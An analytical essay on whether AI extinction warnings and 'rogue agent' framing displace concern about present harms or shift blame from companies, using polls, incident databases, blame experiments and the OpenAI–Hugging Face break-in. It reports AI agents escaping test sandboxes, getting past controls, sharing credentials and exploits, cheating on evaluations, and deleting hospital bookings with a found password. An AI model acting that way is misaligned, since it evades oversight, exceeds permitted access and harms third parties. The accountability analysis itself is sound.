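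The other indicators are also hard to interpret because interest in AI of every kind was growing in 2023. Foundations might have given even more to work on bias if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grants can also take months to approve, so some of the money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. The author considered each piece of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that displacement had happened so far. The evidence makes a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but the warnings could still have slowed its growth. The indicators also don't measure whether companies were held accountable for specific failures.

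### What polls have found since

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the first wave of extinction warnings. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

Overall concern about AI could stay level even if people feared extinction more and other harms less. The polling company YouGov (2025) asked Americans about specific fears in March and June 2025. The first row of the table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned, and the other rows give the share who were very concerned.

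| Concern about AI | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the end of the human race | 37% | 43% |
| Spreading misleading video and audio deepfakes | 58% | 63% |
| Making people more dependent on technology | 45% | 50% |
| Reducing human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% |
| Reducing face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% |

Fear of extinction and fear of present harms rose together, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. But the June poll had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so each change could be partly noise. The rows also aren't independent tests. If the June sample happened to include more people who worry about everything, every row would rise.

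Over a longer period, some fears moved separately. In a large 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. That share then fell and had partly recovered by June 2025. The share of workers who feared losing their jobs or hours to AI was 35% both in July 2023 and nearly two years later. People's worries about their own jobs seem to depend little on their worries about extinction.

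The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). AI systems became more capable during that time, which gave people reasons to worry about jobs whatever they thought about extinction. Because AI keeps changing, trends like this are a poor test of whether extinction warnings affect concern about present harms.

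Comparing groups of people would reduce that problem. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI. If fear of extinction displaces other fears, liberals' concern about bias or data breaches should have fallen relative to conservatives' over those years. The comparison would still have to account for changes in how each group views technology companies.

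Many people who fear extinction also want AI companies held to safety standards. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, after a series of warnings about rogue agents. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. With shares this large, at least about a third of respondents must have held all three views.

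The same poll asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Even after the warnings about rogue agents, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33% chose autonomous agents doing harm. Neither answer describes negligence, so respondents who mainly feared a careless company, with no malicious user or rogue agent involved, had no obvious option to choose.

Different pollsters' figures are hard to compare when their questions differ. Quinnipiac's figure is 73% and YouGov's is 43%, but Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, while YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that wording changed the size of the negative share, but negative views outnumbered positive ones every time. Changes in the answers to one pollster's unchanged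 question are a more reliable guide than gaps between pollsters.

### What incident counts measure

Counts of AI incidents can be used to argue either side. Hoffmann (2025) reports in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's list of harms and near misses, had added 279 incidents in 2025 by October. That was almost a quarter of the just over 1,200 it had collected since its launch in November 2020. A defender of extinction warnings could argue that these additions show people still notice present harms, and a critic could argue that harms are multiplying while everyone talks about extinction.

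The count can't decide between them, because the database depends on news reports:

incidents listed = incidents that happened × share that journalists reported

If the number of incidents tripled while the share that journalists reported fell by half, the database would still grow 1.5 times as fast as before. Crowding out would affect the reported share, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher who used the database to test whether extinction news displaces reports of incidents would be relying on the newsrooms whose choices are being tested.

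Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. It probably has too few of what she calls integration harms, the unintended harms of using AI in a particular setting. Harms that build up gradually, such as students relying too heavily on AI, rarely appear as incidents. The bias can also exaggerate the dangers that worry people who warn of catastrophe. After a month of stories about rogue agents, reporters will probably look harder for similar cases, so the number of listed escapes could rise even if agents escape no more often.

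The largest gap for accountability is in what outsiders can learn about each case. Hoffmann notes that many harms fall between accident and intent, because someone neglected to consider the consequences or recklessly ignored them. To judge such cases with certainty, an outsider would need to know how the company made its decisions, and that information is seldom public. She classifies doubtful cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. If a newspaper reported only that an AI agent had deleted four thousand hospital bookings, the database could list the incident correctly without mentioning the password, the alert or the six-day delay.

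## Does calling an AI "rogue" shift blame from its makers?

The third premise of the crowding-out argument is that people hold a company less responsible for a failure when they hear it described as the act of a rogue machine. If so, heavy coverage could weaken accountability, since each new story about the agent that deleted the hospital's bookings would lead more people to blame the agent.

This worry predates today's AI agents. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned of an "accountability shift", in which people who attribute intent and identity to a language model hold it responsible for its actions and overlook its developers' duties. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, expected corporations to want to shift responsibility to machines. The shift could happen in at least three ways, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

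### Three routes from "rogue" to less blame

The simplest way "rogue" can shift blame is by leading readers to see the system as the one who acted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as getting around controls, exploiting vulnerabilities and entering other companies' systems. Such descriptions can be accurate and still leave out everyone who works at the company. A commentary in Fortune (2026) said "escape" and "hallucinate" also make software sound human, and called this convenient for the companies. Higgins argues that "rogue" also implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, whereas nobody seems to have prohibited hacking in several incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. That objection fits the Hugging Face break-in less well, because OpenAI says the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet.

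Blaming the AI can protect a company this way only if people have a fixed amount of blame to divide between the two, so that blaming the AI more means blaming the company less. If people can blame both in full, calling the AI the culprit neither helps nor hurts the company.

The word "rogue" could also shift blame by making the failure look unforeseeable. People blame a driver less for hitting a child who darted out from behind a van than for hitting one on a marked crossing. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident "unprecedented", and Scientific American noted that "rogue", the word used in headlines, suggests an agent that rebelled or turned malicious. Few people expect a company to plan for a rebellion by its software. This argument assumes that readers take "rogue" to mean nobody could have foreseen the failure. Readers who have heard for years that AI might escape human control could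 easily think the failure was foreseeable.

The third route is to present the failure as proof of the product's power. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims about its products and so helps advertise them. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, makes a similar complaint about the Hugging Face break-in. Houser argues that OpenAI presented a mysterious creature and asked for help reining it in, instead of admitting that it had built a weapon and committed a crime with it. Houser calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that people can pass blame to until the blame disappears.

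This route assumes that people who are impressed by a product go easier on its maker. That may be true of investors, who might think better of a company whose agents can break into well-defended systems. It is probably less true of a hospital manager choosing a supplier, or of a regulator, who has more reason to worry about a powerful product than a weak one.

### Where an investigation starts

Nguyen and colleagues worry more about investigators than about newspaper readers. They argue that investigators who start by asking why a model behaved as it did will soon focus on novelty, complexity and unpredictability, which are the company's best defence. They say companies would like enforcers to treat "who is liable?" as a new and exceptionally hard question.

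Blame becomes a more ordinary question if the investigator starts with the people involved and asks who set the agents' goals, who loosened the rules for the test, who saw the alerts, and who decided to carry on. Nguyen and colleagues treat the roughly nine weeks between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the shutdown of its experiments as a series of management decisions.

Their term "AI model hazards" fits this approach because a hazard, such as a saw without a guard, can be identified without considering intent. "Misalignment" locates the fault inside the model, but a hazard also depends on the surroundings. In the hospital case, the hazard consisted of an agent that would use any password it found, a live password where it was running, and a test that nobody stopped after an alert.

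Some evidence supports the claim that behaviour-first inquiries leave things out. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face incident from outside OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues note that the two organisations acknowledged in their report that they had not covered how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated itself. Those are the central questions for operational accountability. But the omission helps OpenAI only if nobody else asks those questions, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves report that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. They give no example of an investigator misled by the word "rogue".

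They also say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. People worried about catastrophe are most likely to dispute this claim, but the paper's conclusion doesn't depend on it. Either OpenAI failed to control agents it could have controlled, or its managers chose to run agents they could not control. In both cases, an investigator has to ask about the company's decisions.

### Is the machine's blame taken from the company?

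Researchers usually study blame by having people read a short story about a harm and judge everyone involved. If people must divide 100 points of blame, giving more to the machine leaves fewer for the others, but if they rate each party on a separate scale, they can blame the machine heavily without blaming the company any less.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used separate scales, from 0 to 100. In their fourth experiment, 159 participants from Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, a malicious user told it to break into the accounts. In the other, the user only asked it to "generate money quickly", and the system chose hacking by itself. Both versions also described a lapse by the developer. The average ratings of blame were:

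| Blame (0–100) | User ordered the hacking | AI chose the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| AI system | 49 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

When the AI acted on its own initiative, people blamed it more and the user much less, but their blame of the developer hardly changed, and the difference between 78 and 82 is well within what chance would produce. This is the best evidence against the first route, because the story made the AI independent without reducing the developer's blame.

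However, the two versions also differ in what the developer did wrong. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had found during testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other version, the developer had not tested enough. Releasing a system known to be dangerous seems worse than testing one too little, so this difference might have offset any effect of the AI's independence on the developer's blame. A better experiment would keep the developer's lapse the same in both versions.

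An earlier experiment by Carro and Lagnado, with no developer in the story, included a version much closer to the rogue AI of news headlines, in which an AI seeking power decided that it needed money and hacked the bank to get it. People blamed the AI about as much as when it had only chosen how to carry out a user's request (73 against 74), and they blamed the user about as much too (49 against 50). The power-seeking motive made no difference once people thought the AI had chosen the crime.

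Another of their experiments supports the critics more. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user, who had only asked for money, fell from 50 to 28, even though participants could blame everyone as much as they liked. So adding machines to a story can reduce the blame a human receives. A company might benefit in the same way by describing a failure as the work of many interacting agents, but this story didn't include a developer either.

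Other research has mixed results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people blamed both the automation and its designers more when automation caused a crash than when a human caused an equally severe one. The same article cites a study in which people held a self-driving vehicle less responsible for an accident than they held a human driver. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes experiments in which people blamed human-like robots more than machine-like ones, and robots that behaved autonomously more than those that didn't.

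In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found across three studies that people who see a mind in an AI are more likely to blame it for moral wrongs. Carro and Lagnado cite this work as showing that people then also hold humans less accountable, which would support the first route. Joo is more tentative, saying that the studies explored the effect on the company. Overall, this research gives good reason to think that people will blame a machine that appears to act for itself, but much weaker reason to think that its maker benefits. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, the user benefits.

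### When nobody can sue the machine

A court can't make a machine pay damages, so jurors who blame an AI have to shift that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents. These researchers are a different group from the critics of "rogue". In one accident, an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

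About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One assigned the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

Three participants gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript, each assigning 15% of the fault to the AI. The table shows those answers, two rules for reassigning the AI's share, and what one of the three actually did.

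| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Rule 1: the company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Rule 2: every share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first rule treats the AI like an employee, and employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence. The second divides each remaining share by 0.85, the fraction of the fault not assigned to the AI, so that the shares again add up to 100%. The participant in the last row followed neither rule. When the AI was removed from the case, that participant lowered the company's share by ten percentage points and more than doubled the victim's.

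Nguyen, Xu and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) moved at least part of it to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure uses the first rule, which is demanding because it counts even someone who scales up all three shares as leaking. Under the second rule, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

The lower figure is still troubling, because it means that more than a quarter of these answers left a user or a victim with extra fault that scaling can't explain. But the experiment doesn't show how much blame the company would have received if the AI had never been suggested as a culprit, since every participant saw that option first. Participants' tendency to see minds in AI systems also explained little of their blame for the AI, with correlations of only about 0.1, too weak to distinguish from zero. This fits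 poorly with Joo's findings and suggests that some people blame a machine just because it was the last thing to act.

Blaming a user for an AI failure resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

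The idea complicates the critics' case, because a company can avoid proper blame even if nobody says "rogue". Suppose the hospital's supplier announces that an engineer left a live password in the test folder, and dismisses her. The announcement is true and identifies an operational lapse, but it doesn't explain why engineers could test agents within reach of live passwords, or why nobody was responsible for stopping the test when the alert came. Apart from losing the engineer, the managers who could have answered those questions have changed nothing.

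In Carro and Lagnado's story of the vague request, participants could have treated the user as a crumple zone of this kind, because the user went grocery shopping while the AI was running and the developer said that users were supposed to supervise it closely. Few participants seem to have accepted this excuse, since the developer's average blame was 82 and the user's 36. The story also stated outright that the developer had skimped on security tests. Mock jurors had less reason to blame the company in two of their four cases, because Nguyen, Xu and colleagues had deliberately given it no causal part in the harm. Stating the company's lapse may therefore do more to keep blame in the right place than removing the machine from the story.

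### Does the wording itself matter?

If describing AI in human-like language shifts blame, changing the language but not the facts should change people's judgments. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 718 Americans. Each read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant customer the wrong opening hours.

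Human-like wording made little or no difference to the rankings. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit "some effect", so their analysis could provide evidence of no effect rather than only fail to find one. For all three parties' responsibility, the combined results favoured no effect.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. But the data were 3.3 times as likely if their ranking of developers' responsibility had not changed as if it had. This is only moderate evidence of no change, but it is the most direct evidence available on whether catastrophic-risk framing makes people hold AI companies less responsible.

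This evidence is limited. A developer can still rank first for blame even if people blame it much less than before, and the readings were about AI in general, not the failures participants later judged. Hou and colleagues also found that people who had read about catastrophe described a chatbot in more human-like language. Warnings of catastrophe may therefore encourage people to talk about machines in the way the critics fear, even if one session doesn't change whom they hold responsible.

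None of these experiments compared descriptions of the same incident with and without the word "rogue". Carro and Lagnado used the word in one story, about an AI that told a man to hack a bank, but had no matching version without it.

### The leopard and its keeper

Defenders of the warnings have a good reply to the second route, which is that a maker owes more care when its system is harder to control. Suppose a leopard at a roadside zoo has twice opened its cage latch. Both times a keeper wrote to the owner, who did nothing. The leopard then escapes again and mauls a cyclist, and the local paper's headline is "Rogue leopard attacks cyclist".

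Hardly anyone would think the owner less to blame. Leopards need cages because they act on their own, as this one did. The two earlier escapes made the attack foreseeable. If the owner had put up posters advertising the most dangerous cat in the country, they would count against him, since he could hardly claim later that he hadn't known of the danger.

Critics of AI companies already argue this way. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, dismisses the "rogue" story as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It argues this partly on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and could act destructively and deceptively, which is much of what "rogue" describes. An article in Tech Policy Press goes further, arguing that if developers can't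 fully remove the danger, the law should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, whose operator pays for any harm it causes, no matter how careful they were.

Writers can stress the danger and still examine the company's role. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called the incident a warning about systems that developers struggle to contain, and also mentioned reports that OpenAI had been warned about its training methods. Not For Private Gain (2026), which has examined whether OpenAI is keeping the promises it made when it restructured, called the incident "novel and dangerous" and emphasised employees' decisions at every stage. Toh (2026) uses "rogue" in the title of *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* and asks the government to examine systemic failures.

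The experiments support one part of the reply, that evidence of earlier warnings can defeat the excuse that nobody could have known. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment rated the harm as more foreseeable for the developer whose own tests had revealed the danger than for the one that hadn't tested enough (81 versus 62). They did not blame the first developer more, though, so such evidence may not increase blame that is already high.

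The reply also depends on what kind of animal people have in mind. If a family's spaniel bites the postman after nine gentle years, its owner can reasonably say, "He's never done anything like that before." Calling an animal "rogue" usually implies that it used to behave, as the spaniel did. Someone who warns that nobody knows how to control advanced AI is describing something like the leopard. The reply therefore defends catastrophic-risk framing better than rogue-agent framing, though a reporter who uses "rogue" can prevent the confusion by mentioning the earlier escapes.

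A company can still defend itself by arguing that nobody in the industry has better safeguards. That might excuse the engineer who installed them, but it doesn't excuse the managers who decided to rely on them to contain a dangerous AI system. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to examine that decision first.

Investigators also need to know why the animal got out. If the zoo's staff had been feeding the leopard whenever it pawed at the latch, a stronger latch would help for a while, but the leopard would keep looking for a way through. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, reported that OpenAI's agents had worked together to cheat on the task meant to evaluate them, and that the company had missed several chances to notice. The first finding is about the models' behaviour, but it also raises questions for the company, such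 as whether its training had rewarded cheating. Similarly, taking the live password out of the hospital's test folder would prevent one accident, but if the supplier had trained its agent to finish tasks by any available means, the agent could use the next password it found. An investigator who never asked about the agent's behaviour would not know to question the people who chose that training.

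## What the evidence predicts for public discussion of AI incidents

Nobody appears to have measured whether news of a possible AI catastrophe changes how reporters cover ordinary AI failures, or how often officials follow up on them. But research on worry, attention and blame suggests what such a study would find. The table gives five predictions, each with a result that would count against it.

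| Mechanism | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| News space is limited | While a catastrophe story runs, other AI harms get a smaller share of AI coverage | Their share holds steady or rises across several such stories |
| Worry is not a fixed pool | Measured worry about those harms does not fall | People whose fear of catastrophe rises most become less worried about, say, data breaches |
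| Worry spreads between related risks | A vivid incident raises concern about both catastrophe and ordinary lapses | Concern about catastrophe rises while concern about lapses stays level or falls |
| People blame whoever seems to have chosen the act | Blame depends more on how independent the system sounds than on whether the report mentions extinction | With the facts held constant, mentioning extinction changes blame at least as much |
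| Reporters and officials can pursue only so many cases | Small incidents that coincide with a large story draw fewer official responses | Similar small incidents draw as many responses in busy weeks as in quiet ones |

If all five predictions hold, the critics are right that catastrophe stories draw some attention away from other AI harms, but wrong that these stories make people care less about those harms.

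### How much confidence the predictions deserve

The share of coverage given to present harms is almost certain to fall, partly because extra stories about extinction lower it even if editors drop nothing. A fall in the number of stories about present harms would be more informative, but that prediction deserves only moderate confidence. Eisensee and Strömberg showed that big stories push out unrelated ones, but also that one disaster made similar disasters slightly more likely to get on the news.

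The prediction about worry deserves fairly high confidence, at least for brief warnings. It rests on the surveys in Norway and six cities during the pandemic, and on Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The main exception is the fall in rated impact in their second study. Researchers testing the prediction should ask for ratings, not rankings, and decide beforehand how large a fall would matter. A fifth of a point on a ten-point scale would be reasonable, since the results of Hoes and Gilardi's third study suggest a larger average fall is unlikely.

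The evidence supports moderate confidence that a vivid incident raises both kinds of concern. Both rose in YouGov's polls in 2025, but a proper test would compare the same people's answers before and after an incident. Incidents come without warning, so the survey would have to be running already. Even then, a rise in both wouldn't prove that fear had spread from one to the other, because a break-in by a company's own AI agents gives even a calm reader reason to revise both opinions.

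The evidence moderately supports the prediction about blame for the machine and its user, but only weakly supports it for the company. Carro and Lagnado found that blame shifted from user to machine when the AI chose the crime, but they varied the AI's actions, whereas a headline writer changes only how those actions are described. Hou and colleagues found that neither human-like wording nor reading about catastrophe had much effect on the ranking of developers' responsibility. If neither changes blame for the company at all, the most important part of the prediction is wrong. An experiment could test this with four versions of one article about the hospital's deleted bookings. Two would call the agent rogue and two would describe it as software, and one of each pair would include a paragraph about extinction. Readers would then rate their blame for each party on a separate scale.

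The prediction about official responses matters most for accountability, and it deserves the least confidence. It is based on good studies of disaster relief and presidential scandals, but regulators can learn of an AI failure from a complaint or a whistleblower even if no newspaper mentions it.

### What content analyses have found so far

Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian wrote in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (July 2024) that the subject had still received "little analytical attention". They grouped the reports in the AI Incident Database by topic and found that coverage of robots declined after 2018, while reports on chatbots and deepfakes surged in 2023. Self-driving cars formed a clear group throughout.

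Existential risk seems to take up a small part of AI news on average. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in about 7% of articles and societal risks in about half. Coverage at that level is unlikely to crowd out present harms permanently, though existential risk could have dominated AI news in some weeks, and the figures predate the break-ins of 2026.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents from news worldwide. In a January presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their rate relative to all AI events in the news was stable. If extinction warnings were steadily pushing incidents out of the news, that rate should have fallen. But an escaped AI agent also counts as an incident, so dramatic cases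 could have replaced less dramatic ones without changing the rate. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts incidents into 14 themes, such as privacy and child safety, and finds that some gained share, some lost it and others came and went. Comparing the monthly shares with the dates of large extinction stories would be an easy first test of the prediction about coverage.

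*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news emphasises caution about AI more strongly than innovation or collaboration, but a cautionary story can blame a machine, a company or nobody. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) examined whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal held responsible for creating the technology's ethical problems, and whom for solving them. The distinction matters because a journalist may blame an AI agent for a break-in and still expect the company to remedy the harm.

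Naming a company in an incident report doesn't mean that it will respond. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 48 of which had reports that the editors had tagged as responses. One known organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with responses. With so few incidents in the second group, that gap could be chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses, a gap too large to be chance. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents, police and legislators. Of the 163 tagged reports, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. A test of official responses should therefore count regulators' actions separately from company statements.

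*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often officials act. The study used a language model to classify the responses in 6,893 incident records from three databases. Depending on the database, courts, police, regulators or lawmakers featured in 33.5% to 44.6% of records, and denial or avoidance by the responsible party in only 3.3% to 4.4%. Both ranges leave out 2,803 records in which the model found no response. News reports also favour lawsuits over quiet repairs, and they rarely cover a company that avoids the subject by saying nothing. The study used one article per record, usually the earliest, so it misses most later follow-up.

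News coverage can contain much alarm and little blame even when there is no rogue machine to blame. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) analysed English-language headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. Blame appeared in between 3% and 12% of headlines in each phase, and alarm about the disease was far more common throughout. If AI coverage shows the same pattern, that alone won't show that the word "rogue" is the reason.

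None of these studies compared how often articles that mention extinction name a lapse with how often other articles do. The critics need that comparison to support their argument.

### A coding scheme for incident articles

Researchers could fill this gap by having two people answer five yes-or-no questions about each article, without seeing each other's answers.

| Question | Example of a yes | Example of a no |
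|---|---|---|
| Does it name a responsible person or firm? | The supplier that ran the test | A firm that appears only as the victim |
| Does it describe a specific lapse? | An engineer left a live password in the test folder | "Safeguards failed" |
| Does it report a demand for a remedy? | A patients' group wants an independent inquiry | "AI raises difficult questions" |
| Does it mention extinction? | A scientist warns that AI could wipe out humanity | "A dangerous new threat" |
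| Does it describe the system as the actor? | "The agent broke out and attacked" | "The company's test deleted bookings" |

A report can name a firm and also present the models as the actors. The Associated Press headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) does both, though it attributes that account to OpenAI. The OECD monitor's entry on the same event, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, has an AI-generated summary that names three companies and says their models "autonomously escaped", but describes no lapse by any of the companies. Researchers who coded these summaries would be measuring how the software that wrote them describes incidents.

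The answer to the question about the actor should be yes only if the article presents the system as choosing, escaping or disobeying. A coder who counted every active verb would group Nguyen and colleagues' article with the coverage they criticise. They object to the word "rogue", but they also write that about 1,200 agents used a message board to share "discoveries, credentials, and exploits".

Coders also need to record each article's date and length. The date matters because a reporter can't name a lapse that nobody has disclosed yet, so each article should be compared with what was public that day. Length matters because long articles have room for both extinction risk and operational details such as passwords, which could make the two topics seem to go together.

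Five yes-or-no questions should be easier to agree on than the 32 categories that Popchanovska and colleagues used. Their two human annotators chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of 300 records. A language model could do the work faster, but the one in the measles study missed some instances of blame. If a model found only 70% of the articles that name a lapse, a real difference between 40% and 30% would appear as one between 28% and 21%, which would be harder to detect.

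### How many articles a test would need

Suppose 40% of incident articles name a specific lapse in ordinary weeks, and researchers want to detect a fall to 30% when extinction is in the news. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of articles needed in each group is:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 356

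The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.35 is the average of the two shares. With the model that misses 30% of the lapses, the requirement rises to about 592.

This formula treats every article as independent, but ten articles about one break-in often draw on the same press release. If the correlation between articles about the same incident is 0.1, the researchers must multiply by:

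1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

Researchers now need about 677 articles per group, from 68 incidents. If the correlation is 0.3, which is plausible when every reporter relies on the company's own account, they need about 1,318 articles per group. At a correlation of 0.1, they need at least about 36 incidents per group no matter how many articles they collect, so the thousands of stories about Hugging Face can't settle the question.

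There are enough incidents to study. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. But when Richards and colleagues downloaded the database, it held an average of only about five reports per incident. The number of reports for an incident often depends on how long one volunteer kept searching, so researchers would have to look for more articles themselves.

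OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a larger source, which draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the monitor works in four-day windows and may list a later article as a new incident. The explanation of what went wrong often appears in later articles, so researchers should merge these entries by hand.

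Official responses are harder to study because each incident counts only once. To detect a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of incidents that draw an official response, a study would need 356 small incidents per group, or about two years of the database's entries at the 2025 rate. If the fall were only three percentage points, as it was for disaster relief, the study would need about 4,100 per group.

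### Separating extinction talk from severity

The obvious test is to compare articles that mention extinction with articles that don't. It could easily give the wrong answer, because severe incidents attract both talk of extinction and closer investigation. In this invented example, mentioning extinction has no effect:

| Articles | Total | Name a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents, with extinction | 150 | 90 (60%) |
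| Severe incidents, without extinction | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Minor incidents, with extinction | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Minor incidents, without extinction | 180 | 36 (20%) |
| All with extinction | 170 | 94 (55%) |
| All without extinction | 230 | 66 (29%) |

Articles that mention extinction appear almost twice as likely to name a lapse, but only because most of them are about severe incidents. A similar error could favour the critics if companies have disclosed least about the most frightening incidents, because extinction talk would then seem to crowd out reporting of lapses that no reporter could have known about.

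Comparing articles about the same incident removes differences in severity. Researchers should also compare articles from the same outlet where they can, since *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets emphasise different AI risks. Even then, differences between articles may reflect reporters' existing interests rather than the effect of the framing, because a reporter who chooses to write about extinction may never have been interested in operational details such as passwords.

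A better design uses news about extinction risk that is unrelated to the incidents, such as a book release scheduled months ahead. Researchers would compare small incidents from that week with similar ones from the weeks before and after. They should exclude incidents that companies could choose when to disclose. They also can't draw the incidents from news databases, because those would miss any story the book crowded out completely. Legally required breach notices would be a safer source.

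In September 2026, the Associated Press warned journalists against describing AI systems as if they think or want things, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The warning may have created a natural experiment on the wording of incident reports. If the agency's own reporters followed the advice, they should have started describing machines as the actors less often, regardless of which incidents occurred. Researchers could compare their articles from before and after the warning with those of another news agency. If Associated Press reporters stopped using "rogue" but named no more lapses than before, the word had probably not been keeping lapses out of their stories.

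## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test case

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 produced headlines about "rogue" agents, and a new wave of extinction warnings followed in September. Two months of decisions by people at OpenAI contributed to the break-in, so the case can show whether anyone asked about those decisions while the public was hearing about runaway machines. It is a better test of who or what gets blamed for a failure than of whether the failure gets attention, because an event this large was unlikely to go unnoticed.

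### Two months of decisions

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, without open access to the internet. It ran the models without some of the safeguards on its public products so that the results would show everything they could do. In a blog post on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that these tests were also not covered by its monitors, which check agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

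The choice of tasks mattered too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Agents that were stuck, sometimes on a task that may have had no solution, looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and that training then reinforced it.

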